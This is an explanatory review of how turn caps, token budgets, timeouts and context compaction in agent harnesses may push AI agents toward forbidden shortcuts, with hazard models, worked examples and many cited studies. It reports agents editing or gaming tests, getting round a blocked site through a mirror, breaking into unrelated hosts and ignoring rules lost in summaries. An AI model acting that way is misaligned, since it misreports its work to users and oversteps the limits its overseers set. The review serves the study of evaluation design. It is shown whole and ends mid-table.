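# Turn limits, token budgets and timeouts as unintended pressure on AI agents

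## Limits in an agent harness and what happens when one is reached

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by using software tools. It runs commands, reads and edits files or searches the web, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. The model itself only produces text, so a second program, the harness, sends it input, carries out the tool calls it writes, and decides when the run is over. Harnesses commonly also cap the length of a run in model replies, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), minutes or money. Engineers set these limits to contain costs and to stop runs that are making no progress. Such limits resemble workplace deadlines, which people sometimes break rules to meet. Whether agents do the same matters to anyone who deploys them, and to researchers who measure how often agents misbehave, because those researchers run their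 tests inside harnesses that have limits too.

### One run from start to finish

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer to the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies without a tool call. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is usually the code it leaves on the user's machine, not this final message.

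Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one such run in its developer documentation. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. In its first reply, the model asks to run the tests, and the harness returns the output, which shows three failures. In its second reply, the model asks to read the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The fourth reply is plain text reporting that the bug is fixed, and since it contains no tool call, the harness ends the run.

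Each of these replies is a turn, so the run took four. A step cap, or turn limit, is the largest number of turns that the harness allows. With a cap of two, the run would have stopped after the model had seen the failures and read the code, but before it made the edit. A cap of three would have allowed the edit but not the closing report, because the final text also counts as a turn. A run that reaches the cap ends with an error code and no final response. Bolin uses "turn" differently, for the whole stretch between a user's message and the agent's answer, which may contain hundreds of tool calls.

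### The kinds of limit

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* gives two reasons for having limits. A model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic chance of finishing, and a command it launches can run for an extremely long time or hang indefinitely. In both cases the run keeps using paid tokens or occupying a machine that other runs may need. Inspect offers a limit for nearly everything a harness can count, and its documentation gives an example value for each, though not as a recommendation.

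| Limit | What the harness counts | Example value in Inspect | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step cap | Model replies | 300 | Ends loops that make no progress |
| Message limit | All messages, tool results included | 30 | The same, with a finer count |
| Token budget | Text that the model reads and writes over the run | 500K | Contains cost |
| Cost cap | The price of those tokens | $2.00 | Contains cost directly |
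| Wall-clock timeout on a run | Elapsed time | 15 minutes | Frees the machine, catches hangs |
| Wall-clock timeout on a command | Elapsed time of one tool call | 3 minutes | Keeps one command from using up the run |

These units do not convert simply into one another. For example, a model reply and the tool result that follows it count as two messages. With a limit of 30 messages, if a system message and the task take up the first two and each reply makes one tool call, the agent gets 14 turns rather than 30.

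Token budgets are even less intuitive, because the harness resends the whole conversation at every turn. Bolin concedes that the total data sent therefore grows quadratically over a conversation. Suppose that each turn adds 2,000 tokens. The first call then handles 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000, and *n* calls together handle 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1). Inspect's example sets a limit of 500K, which its code treats as 512,000 tokens, and this agent would reach it in its 23rd turn. Inspect also lets researchers count only the text that the model writes. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added each turn, the same limit lasts 1,024 turns.

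Delays outside the run count toward a wall-clock timeout. An agent with a 15-minute limit may spend much of it waiting for an overloaded model provider to answer. UK AISI therefore adds a "working limit", which excludes time the run spends waiting on shared resources, and advises researchers to keep an ordinary time limit as a backstop. Models can have some control over timeouts on single commands. The shell tool in Codex, for example, has a timeout setting that the model may fill in with each command. Spending can go somewhat over a cost cap in Anthropic's harness, which compares spending with the cap only after a reply has arrived, so the reply that reaches the cap still completes.

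The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and reply combined, that a model can handle in one call. Unlike the other limits, it is not chosen by the engineer. Every tool result adds to the conversation, so a long run will eventually fill the window. In Inspect's standard agent, which UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* describes, a full window ends the run unless the researcher has arranged something else. The usual arrangement is compaction, in which the harness shortens or summarises older messages and lets the run continue. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, this happens by default when the input reaches 90% of the window. If the agent has a tool for keeping notes, the harness can first warn it to save what matters. Compaction loses information, and Anthropic cautions that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive the summary. A rule such as "do not touch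 the tests" in the opening message could be lost this way. Anthropic advises developers to put lasting rules in a separate file, which the harness sends again with every request.

### What the harness does at the limit

When an Inspect run hits a limit, it ends without crashing. In the example with a 30-message limit, the harness stops calling the model and passes whatever output exists at that point to the scorer. UK AISI expects nearly all such runs to score "incorrect", because the standard agent loops until the model calls a special submit tool with its answer, and an agent that runs out of messages has usually not done so.

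Other harnesses make more use of the work done before a limit is reached. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study of how agents should direct their own work, describes a harness that forces a run that has exhausted its budget to submit an answer it already has. Inspect makes an exception when one agent hands a subtask to another as a tool call. If the second agent reaches its limit, the first receives a message saying so and carries on.

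An agent that reaches a limit can lose all credit or have its unfinished attempt judged as it stands, depending on the setup. In a coding task, the files stay as the last command left them, whether or not anyone scores the run.

### How much of the limit reaches the agent

A limit is set in the harness's settings and may not appear in the text the model reads. A silent limit is one the harness enforces without telling the agent. An announced limit appears in the agent's input, either once at the start or repeatedly as a countdown.

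By default, Inspect's standard agent does not tell the model about any limit on its run. Its instructions, which UK AISI prints in full, ask the model to submit the best possible answer, to reason before acting, and to call the submit tool when done, but they do not mention limits. They also tell the model that "you can always send more messages" with further tool calls, which becomes false if a researcher sets a limit of 30 messages and changes nothing else. Inspect provides a function that returns how much of a limit remains, but the researcher has to choose to add that information to the conversation.

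The benchmark in *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent check its remaining budget. The agent must label millions of items, such as product listings, with far too few tokens to send each one to a model, so it has to build something that uses fewer tokens, for instance a small program. Each run is limited to 10 hours and 5 million tokens. Output tokens count double, and input tokens that the provider has stored from an earlier call count a tenth. The agent is told in its instructions that the harness will stop the run when either limit is reached. It is also told to check regularly how much is left, using one tool for time and another for tokens.

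Many agents managed their token budgets badly. Of 60 runs, across ten models and three tasks, the harness stopped 21 at the token limit, and in eight of those the agent had not delivered the required output file. In one run GPT 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reasoned that it should monitor the budget, then launched a script that labelled thousands of items through separate model calls, and the budget ran out soon afterwards. At the other extreme, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, declared one task complete after labelling 49 items, with nearly 4.95 million tokens unused. These results are about task success, but they also show that an agent can have full access to its budget and still act as if it had none, so a researcher cannot infer from the existence of a counter that the limit affected the agent's choices.

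Dahal and colleagues instead have the harness tell the agent how much of its budget remains. They count model calls, allowing 100 on reasoning problems and 1,200 on ProgramBench, a task in which the agent has to rebuild a program from its observed behaviour. For the simpler of their two agents, the opening instructions state the total. Each time the agent uses another tenth of its calls, the harness adds a line to the conversation stating how many it has used and how many remain. When nine tenths are gone, the harness sends a message headed "FINISH NOW", which orders the agent to submit its best answer on that turn and warns that the system will otherwise submit the latest piece of work, which may not be the one the agent prefers. An agent that obeys stops at about 90 of its 100 calls, so the cap only stops agents that ignore the order.

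A single run of their second agent contains both arrangements. The agent plans in four stages, each with its own prompts, and every stage uses calls from the same allowance. Only the stage that weighs the options gets the budget figures. Dahal and colleagues deliberately withhold them from the stage that generates the options, so that promising ideas that would use much of the budget are listed before anything rules them out for that reason. The workers that carry out the chosen plan receive the task, some earlier results and a written instruction, so they get the budget only if that instruction mentions it. Besides asking whether a study announced its limit, one therefore has to ask which of the model's calls included the figure, and in particular whether the calls that edit files and run commands did.

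### Workarounds, harm rates and implicit deadlines

Suppose the agent with the failing tests has two turns left and its repair did not work. It can use them to report that one test still fails and explain what it tried. Or it can use one turn to change the test to expect the wrong value the code returns, and the other to announce that everything passes. The second option is a workaround, meaning an action that reaches the goal in a way that the rules or the evident intent of the task forbid. The evident intent can be open to argument, because a test is sometimes wrong and correcting it is then good work. In this case, the user asked for working code, and the code still returns the wrong value.

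The scoring can make the workaround attractive. If the scorer only reruns the test file, the edited test gets full marks, while the truthful report gets zero, the same as a run that hit the cap.

The harm rate of an agent is the share of its runs that contain at least one unsafe or forbidden action, and the workaround rate is the same measure for workarounds. A run with five edited tests therefore counts the same as a run with one. Sonthalia and colleagues report one workaround in 60 runs, a rate of 1.7%. Their harness blocked web pages that would reveal the benchmark's answers, with the message "This resource is prohibited. Do not attempt to circumvent." In one run GLM 5.3 Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, found a site blocked and knowingly used a mirror to fetch a detector trained partly on the benchmark's data. An automated judge found this case by reading the records of all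 60 runs. Its instructions treated failed attempts to get the answers as clean, so the rate of attempts may be higher. All 60 runs had the same budget, so the figure doesn't show whether the budget contributed.

An implicit deadline is a harness limit that changes an agent's behaviour as a deadline would, without being designed as one. The cap of 30 messages might be an example, but the "FINISH NOW" order is not, because Dahal and colleagues wrote it to make the agent finish. If an agent reports a failing test with fifty turns left but edits the test with two left, its turn cap has worked as an implicit deadline, whatever the engineer intended. A silent cap can have this effect only if the agent suspects, from its training or from the look of the conversation, that a limit exists. Even without that suspicion, a silent cap can change the harm rate by cutting runs off before anything goes wrong,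 which is a different effect from pressure.

Ordinary caps on turns, tokens and time may lead agents to take more forbidden shortcuts than they would with looser limits. If one laboratory tests a model with 30 messages, another tests the same model with 300 turns, and their harm rates differ, the caps alone could explain the difference. A reader comparing two different models across these laboratories would also be comparing harnesses. Direct evidence on the effect of caps is scarce, because most experiments that vary a limit measure whether the agent completes its task, and most experiments that count violations create the pressure by writing it into the prompt.

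## How a limit could raise or lower the rate of unsafe actions

A limit can change an agent's harm rate in at least four ways, one that lowers it and three that raise it. A shorter run has fewer steps at which something can go wrong. But an agent that expects the run to end soon may find a forbidden shortcut more attractive. The limit may also leave too little room for the permitted way of doing the task, or for the checks that the rules require. Compaction may also remove the rules from the conversation.

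| Route | What the limit changes | Expected effect of a tighter limit | Does it need the agent to notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Number of steps at which a violation can occur | Less harm | No |
| Anticipation | Appeal of a shortcut near the end | More harm | Yes |
| Infeasibility | Whether any permitted route still fits | More harm on tasks that no longer fit | Yes |
| Lost rules | Whether the model's input still contains the rules | More harm if the context limit is tighter, less if the step cap is | No |

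### Adding up the risk over a run

Let *h*(*t*) be the chance that an agent commits its first violation at step *t*, given that it has committed none so far. Statisticians call this a hazard. To get through a run cleanly, the agent has to get through step 1, which has a chance of 1 − *h*(1), then step 2, and so on. The harm rate over *N* steps is the chance that it fails to do so:

harm rate = 1 − (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*N*))

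*N* is the number of steps the run actually takes, which equals the cap only if the run reaches it. If the chance of harm is a constant 0.2% at each step, the harm rate is 9.5% after 50 steps and 33.0% after 200.

Researchers already apply this arithmetic to ordinary failures. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) models an agent as having a constant chance of failing per unit of time on long tasks, which gives each agent a half-life. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard example of an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and so has a less than even chance of getting 69 steps in a row right.

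Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, apply the same reasoning to safety rules. They prove that if the hazard is at least ε at each of *n* opportunities to break a rule, the harm rate is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^*n*, even if the steps are not independent. Because *n* counts opportunities rather than steps, a cap does not always make an agent safer. An agent that spends forty turns reading files has no opportunity in those turns to break a rule about deleting them, so removing the turns would not reduce the risk. The bound also requires the hazard to stay at or above ε. If the hazard instead starts at 1% and halves at every opportunity, the harm rate never exceeds 2%, however long the run.

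An unsafe action does harm only if the attempt succeeds. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) splits the hazard into the chance that the agent attempts something forbidden and the chance that the environment allows it. In one study it cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. A limit could make an agent attempt forbidden actions much more often without changing the harm rate, if the sandbox blocks every such attempt.

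The formula gives the effect of truncation directly. If the hazards stay the same when the budget changes, a larger budget never lowers the harm rate, because extra steps can only add risk. How much harm a cap prevents depends on when violations tend to happen. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 trials of a waiting game modelled on the marshmallow test, in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or hold out for one twice as large. The agent took the small reward at the outset in 6.2% of trials, and by the end it had done so in 17.6%. Taking the reward broke no rule, so the result is relevant here only for its timing. If violations also cluster early in a run, halving the cap would prevent far less than half of them.

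### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, an agent has a 0.2% chance of a first violation at each step. If it knows its cap, the chance rises to 2% in each of the last ten steps before the cap. One of its two tasks takes 45 steps. The other never finishes, so the agent works until the harness stops it.

| Task | Agent knows the cap | Harm rate, cap of 200 | Harm rate, cap of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
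| Takes 45 steps | Yes | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| Takes 45 steps | No | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Never finishes | Yes | 44.1% | 24.6% |
| Never finishes | No | 33.0% | 9.5% |

Suppose an agent needs 45 steps to finish a task, and each step has a 0.2% chance of causing harm, rising to 2% in the last ten steps before a known cap. Under a cap of 200, the agent finishes long before the risky stretch begins at step 191, so its chance of causing harm is 1 − 0.998^45, or 8.6%. Under a cap of 50, the risky stretch begins at step 41, so the agent takes 40 steps at 0.2% and five at 2%. Its chance of causing harm nearly doubles to 1 − (0.998^40 × 0.98^5), or 16.6%, although the agent finishes the task under either cap.

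On the task that never finishes, the agent takes all ten risky steps under either cap. It takes 190 ordinary steps before them under the looser cap and only 40 under the tighter one, so the rate of harm is 44.1% under the looser cap and 24.6% under the tighter one. Lowering the cap from 200 to 50 steps therefore reduces harm by almost 20 points on this task but raises it by 8 points on the other.

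The rows for an agent that does not know its cap show the truncation effect, which is the change in harm rate caused only by the harness cutting a run short. Truncation lowers the rate from 33.0% to 9.5% on the endless task and does not change it on the 45-step task. The anticipation effect is the difference in harm rate between an agent that knows its cap and one that doesn't. Under the cap of 50, it is 8 percentage points on the 45-step task and 15 on the endless task.

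An average over many tasks can hide both effects. If 71% of the tasks in a benchmark resembled the 45-step task and the rest never finished, the average harm rate would be 18.9% under either cap, and a researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that the cap made no difference.

A known cap is also most dangerous for tasks that only just fit within it. The harm rate for the 45-step task peaks at 23.8% when the cap is exactly 45, and a cap of 55 or more has no effect on the rate. This result assumes that the agent reacts to the cap only in the last ten steps. Nobody has measured the hazard rate near a cap well enough to say whether ten is the right number, or whether the hazard rises at all.

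A measured rise in unsafe actions near a cap would not by itself show that the limit caused it. Most runs still going near a cap are on hard tasks, because the easy ones have finished, and agents may break more rules on hard tasks at any stage. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains that differences between tasks can look like a hazard that changes within a task. If half of all tasks carry no risk and the other half carry a 2% risk of a violation at every step, the average hazard begins at 1%. By step 100 most of the risky runs have already had their violation, and the hazard among the remaining clean runs has fallen to about 0.2%, though no agent has changed its behaviour. Distinguishing such a mixture from a real change requires an experiment that varies the limit on the same tasks.

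### Why an agent might act differently near the end

The simplest reason a limit might raise the rate of unsafe actions is that language models learn from text people wrote, and people often write about cutting corners before a deadline. Bogdanov and colleagues found similarly human language in the explanations their agents gave for taking the small reward. In the last six steps of the game, 19.7% of these explanations cited tiredness, boredom or accumulated effort, compared with 10.6% over the whole game. A program does not get tired after 15 decisions, so the agents presumably picked up this language from the way people talk about waiting. The researchers do not claim that the explanations reveal the cause of the choice. Their prompts may also have invited such language, since they told some agents to act as a child or as someone who craves marshmallows.

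Training under limits could also raise the rate of unsafe actions. In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly attempts tasks, usually with a fixed maximum length, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) tests simple simulated agents in this setting. In one game, the agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump and gain 1 point but land in a trap where it loses a point at every later step. An agent that can see how much time remains learns to wait and jump on the last step, because the attempt ends before it loses any points. A coding agent that edits a test on its last turn, leaving the code broken, is in a similar position because the code causes trouble only after the run ends.

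An agent could also arrive at a shortcut by planning rather than from habit. In another of these games, the agent drives a car behind a slow queue and earns a reward only if it reaches the exit in time. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the game. (In the remaining 10% of cases the car presumably stays where it is.) If the car is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking wins 80% of the time and waiting wins 50%, so the agent should overtake. With two steps left, waiting first and overtaking only if that fails wins 90% of the time, while overtaking at once wins 88%. The best policy from there is therefore to wait until the last step before overtaking. Pardo and colleagues found that an agent with a clock learned to adapt in this way, while agents without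 one settled on fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous moves.

These were small networks that learned from reward alone. Overtaking broke no rule of the game and risked only the agent's own reward. A language model trained to respect instructions may not break a rule for a chance of success as readily as these networks risked their reward. The games show that a deadline can make risk-taking the best plan for an agent that cares only about the outcome.

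Time pressure alone does not reliably make people cheat, so the human evidence usually used to support the analogy is weaker than it first appeared. In *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012) asked participants to roll a die under a cup and report the number, which determined their pay. Some had to answer quickly and others had ample time. Time pressure increased cheating in two experiments with 72 people each. *Does Honesty Require Time?* (2020) reports two preregistered attempts to repeat the second experiment, with 428 and 297 participants, and neither found the effect. The data were about 16 times more likely under the hypothesis of no effect in one attempt, and nearly 10 times more likely in the other. Studies with other designs did not find that time pressure increased cheating either. In *Time pressure and honesty in a deception game*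 (2019), a study of 1,389 people, those under time pressure were more honest. *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect among 764 people. These experiments also limit seconds of thought, whereas a turn cap limits the number of actions, and an agent on its last turn can often reason at length before it acts. A closer parallel is a person who can see that honest work will miss the deadline, and the experiments provide little evidence about that situation. A model might still imitate hurried cheating, because it learns from how people write about deadlines, whether or not the laboratory results hold up.

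### When the permitted route no longer fits

Suppose the agent with the failing tests has instructions to run the whole test suite before it reports. The suite takes five minutes, and the harness kills any command after three, so the agent has no permitted way to do what the user asked. It can report that it could not run the suite, or it can delete the slow tests or claim a pass it never saw.

This kind of command timeout can affect an agent's behavior without being announced, because the agent sees its command fail. If a cap on the whole run is unannounced, the agent can't tell that the task no longer fits, so it works as usual until the harness stops it, and the cap only truncates the run. When an agent knows about a limit, rules that require checks are the most likely to be broken, because checks use up steps without bringing the task closer to completion. *Why Agents Compromise Safety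 Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) lists step budgets too small for the required checks as one source of "agentic pressure".

There is good evidence that agents break rules when a task has no honest solution, but most of it comes from tasks that are impossible for reasons other than a limit. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, consists of coding tasks whose tests contradict their written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Some models edited the tests despite explicit instructions not to. Others left the tests alone and changed how values were compared, so that any value counted as equal to the expected one, or wrote code that detected the test inputs and returned the expected answers only for those. Some added a call counter to a function so that it could return different outputs for the same input.

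Incidents outside such benchmarks follow a similar pattern. Bouke examined 22 public reports of agents that went beyond their permitted scope. In six of them, the agent could not have completed its task within that scope, and nine more gave too little detail to tell. One of the six is an Anthropic cyber evaluation in which the practice target expired after 24 hours, making the task impossible. Nobody had intended this time limit as a test of the agent's restraint. The model broke into an unrelated host, and stopped when it realised that the host had no connection with its exercise. In another of the six, from the UK AI Security Institute, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed. This suggests that an agent's belief that its task is impossible may matter as much as whether the task is actually impossible.

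The largest figure comes from a cyber evaluation in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible, though. Agents may also have spent more steps on the unsolved tasks, in which case some of the difference comes from having more opportunities to break rules, not from a stronger inclination to do so.

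### When the rules drop out of view

Compaction can lead to unsafe actions by changing the model's input, even if the model never considers when the run will end. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a case in which a user attached a condition to a job in their inbox. The summary dropped the condition and recast the job as deleting promotional and spam emails. An agent that continues from such a summary can violate the user's condition while following the instructions in its input exactly.

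*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break a rule after their context is compacted into a summary. Each test session opened with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of harmless work and then a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was still in view. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of sessions, compared with 47% when no rule had been stated. When Chen edited the summaries for one model, GLM-5.1, it broke the rule in 60% of sessions if the summary left the rule out and in none if the same summary included it. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for rules particular to an organisation and by 6 for general safety norms, such as protecting personal data, which models tend to follow without being told. Chen deliberately used short summaries.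 Shortening them from 300 words to 15 raised the violation rate from 7% to 28%, so the size of the effect depends on a setting that engineers choose to save tokens.

The limit at which compaction starts determines how often an agent runs this risk. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) varied this limit from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average at 160,000 tokens, and at most once or twice at 380,000. The paper's ProgramBench tasks came with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules and the tenth dropped nearly two. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping about half a rule per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex nearly all three.

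Salle and colleagues found that the cheating in their runs began before the first compaction, so lost rules cannot explain why it started. They suggest that the cheating may be partly why the rules were lost, since an agent already breaking a rule has little incentive to copy it into its notes.

A step cap and a context limit can therefore have opposite effects on whether an agent keeps its safety rules. A low step cap may end the run before the first compaction, so the rules are never summarized away, while a low compaction threshold puts them at risk sooner. Even without compaction, a model can become less likely to follow a rule it was given much earlier. Shen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a safety rule and, after a long stretch of unrelated conversation, a task to which the rule still applied. The model completed the task unsafely in 1.0% of cases when the new request restated the rule,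 and in 12.4% when the rule appeared only in the earlier conversation.

### Agents that cannot see the limit, or that stop

The main objection to the idea of an implicit deadline is that an agent cannot respond to a cap if nothing hints at it. In that case *h*(*t*) is the same whatever the cap, and a tighter cap can only lower the harm rate or leave it unchanged. In the trap game, Pardo and colleagues' agent without a clock could not learn to time its jump, and its best option was to stay put. It is unclear how many safety evaluations give the agent no hint of the cap. Bouke reviewed 102 evaluations and for 90 could not determine whether the agent was told its budget.

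An agent can still learn a limit that it is never told about. Pardo and colleagues point out that if the time limit never varies in training, an agent can work out how much time remains by measuring how much has passed. A language model trained on many runs of 100 turns could in principle learn to expect an end around then. It might hurry at turn 90 of a run that allows 300, and it would have no warning of a cap of 30. A researcher who examined only the evaluation's settings would miss this implicit deadline, because it would come from the training harness.

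Knowing about a limit can also make an agent more cautious. In a third game, an agent loses a point for each move and earns a reward if it reaches a goal within three steps. The agent with a clock learned to stay put when it was too far away to arrive in time, while the agent without one headed for the nearest goal and lost points. For a coding agent, the equivalent of staying put is to stop and report that the work is unfinished.

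In Bouke's model, a run can end in a violation or a safe stop, whichever comes first. If an agent on an impossible task has a chance *e* of a violation and a chance *g* of a safe stop at every step, the harm rate can never exceed *e* / (*e* + *g*), however long the run. In the worked example's endless task with a silent cap, an invented 2% chance per step that the agent gives up and says so lowers the harm rate from 33.0% to 9.0% after 200 steps, and from 9.5% to 6.1% after 50 steps. An agent that often stops is safer, and its harm rate depends much less on the cap. An announced cap of 50 steps that raised only the chance of stopping, say from zero to 20% in the last ten steps, would lower the harm rate slightly, from 9.5% to 8.5%.

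Salle and colleagues note that agents on PaperBench, which asks them to replicate research papers, tend to stop early, so the harness answers any message without a tool call by telling the agent to continue and that it has plenty of time left. On ImpossibleBench, giving GPT-5 a way to flag a task for a human cut its cheating rate on one set of tasks from 54% to 9%. Bouke cautions that the new option may have changed the model's whole approach, so the drop does not show that the model stopped safely in every case where it would otherwise have cheated.

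This depends on the harness giving the agent a working way to abort the task. In one incident that Bouke reviewed, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort an impossible task with a command that failed because of a misconfiguration. It tried to give up seven more times, but the run continued. The incident is among the 20 in which an agent's actions had an effect outside the permitted scope.

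## Whether agents notice turns, tokens and elapsed time

To respond to a limit, an agent needs some idea of how much it has used and how much the harness allows. The harness tracks both, but the model sees only its input text, which shows turns, tokens and elapsed time to very different degrees. Experiments on this question measure whether agents reach a deal, estimate a quantity correctly or stop on time. None measures rule-breaking, so they can show that an agent notices a limit but not that the limit leads it to take forbidden shortcuts.

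### Turns

Turns are the easiest of the three to track, because the harness resends the conversation with every call. An agent on its ninth turn has its eight earlier replies in its input and can count them, unless compaction has replaced some with a summary.

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, tested whether agents can plan around this kind of limit. Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, played a hiring manager and a job candidate bargaining over salary, vacation days, start date and other terms. At each turn an agent could accept the latest offer, make a new one or walk away. Each pair had a limit of between five and nine messages in total. At every limit, at least 98 of 100 pairs reached a deal, and in all five failures among the 500 pairs, one side chose to walk away.

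The same model did far worse when the limit was 240, 300 or 360 seconds and the agents were told it only at the start. They closed 12 deals in 300 attempts, or 4%. They had enough messages to agree, since these negotiations averaged 6.7 messages and 99 of 100 pairs had earlier settled within five. The agents seem to have kept bargaining without noticing that time was almost up.

Sehgal and colleagues call this a diagnostic contrast, not a matched comparison. Under the time limit, messages used up time at 150 words a minute, whereas under the turn limit a long message used no more of the limit than a short one. They report turn-limit results for this one model only. The result also concerns limits the agents knew about. Under a silent cap, an agent could count its turns equally well but would have no total to compare them with.

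### Elapsed time

The conversation doesn't show elapsed time unless the harness or a tool records it there. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which may take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre chip, 8 through an online service and 20 on consumer hardware. The model's input doesn't show which of these applies, and some providers now offer the same model at more than one speed.

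Garikaparthi gave 68 short tasks to GPT-5, GPT-4o and two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, and asked the models beforehand how long each task would take them. The median estimate was 6.1 times the true duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Their estimates correlated with the true duration (0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.35 for GPT-4o), but the small models' estimates had no significant relation to it. GPT-5 was also asked to pick the slower of two tasks, and in the 11 pairs where the harder-looking task finished sooner, it was right only twice. This suggests that it judged by apparent difficulty, though the sample is small, and in the example Garikaparthi gives, the two tasks differed by only 0.7 seconds.

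Estimating how long a task had taken was no easier. After some longer tasks with tools, GPT-4o said that runs lasting ten minutes had taken 30 seconds. An agent that underestimated time this badly would see no reason to hurry shortly before a 15-minute timeout, even if it knew about the timeout.

Writing the remaining time into the conversation can help. When Sehgal and colleagues added a note such as "137 seconds left" to every message, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed 32% of deals instead of 4%. The agents' first offers were worth no more than before, but the odds that the other side accepted a given offer were about six times as high. The effect also appeared without the artificial speaking rate, where the deal rate rose from 1% to 84% under a 30-second limit.

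Other models gained less. The improvement was statistically significant in five of ten combinations of model and reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals with or without the clock, so its failures could reflect poor timing or poor bargaining. Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off closed about 31% of deals without the clock and 32% with it.

Sehgal and colleagues then tested two other ways of keeping agents aware of the deadline, using three models. In one, every message repeated the total limit but not the time left. In the other, the instructions told the agent to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each move. The table gives the change in deal rate, in percentage points, compared with agents that were told the limit only once. It has two figures for showing the time left because the researchers repeated that test alongside each of the others.

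| Model | Total limit repeated | Agent told to estimate the time | Time left shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7 | +12 | +28 and +27 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | +4 | +34 | +21 and +22 |
| GPT-5-mini | −3 | −2 | +9 and +19 |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better with its own time estimates than with a clock, so it could apparently track time but did not do so unprompted. Tracking time was easier in this set-up than it would be in practice, because the agents knew the rule of 150 words a minute and could work out most of the elapsed time from the transcript. An ordinary harness gives a model no such conversion rate.

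Replacing the countdown with the words "Deadline approaching-act with urgency" produced more deals still, although the message contained no information about the time. The agents may therefore respond more to urgent wording than to the time left. The "FINISH NOW" message in Dahal and colleagues' harness combines a count of remaining calls with urgent wording, so either could cause a change in behaviour after it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, likewise found that models could shorten their answers without losing accuracy when users expressed urgency. They also report that models can to some extent convert the length of a dialogue into time, and that this ability varies with model size and reasoning ability.

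A model can also have the time in its input and make little use of it. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested 18 models on conversations in which an agent had looked something up earlier and the user then asked a question that depended on it. The agent could answer from the earlier result or repeat the lookup. The better choice depended on how quickly the information goes out of date, which is within seconds for a stock price but may be years for a published regulation. The researchers scored each decision against the judgment of human annotators, with random guessing scoring 50%. Without timestamps the best model scored just above 55%, and with a timestamp on every message none scored above 65%. The Qwen3 models cited a timestamp in at most about 3% of their written reasoning.

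The models in that study looked things up more often as conversations grew longer, whether or not they had timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models may treat the number of turns as a sign of how old their information is. If agents judge deadlines in the same way, an agent might hurry after a hundred quick turns, even though little time has passed, but not after waiting an hour for a single command. This is conjecture, because the study tested how models handle stale information and gave no agent a deadline.

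#### Agents that can read a clock

Coding agents can track time more easily than these negotiators and chat models, because they can ask the operating system for the time and the logs they read often contain timestamps and durations. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested three recent agents on 222 tasks, from exam questions to software projects and machine-learning research. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ran in the Claude Code harness, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex. Each agent attempted each task three times and was told to work for a stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours. The longest period requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest.

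| Agent | Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | Growth in runtime when the request was 16 times longer | Typical error when forecasting its own runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times | 2.6 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times | 3.8 times |
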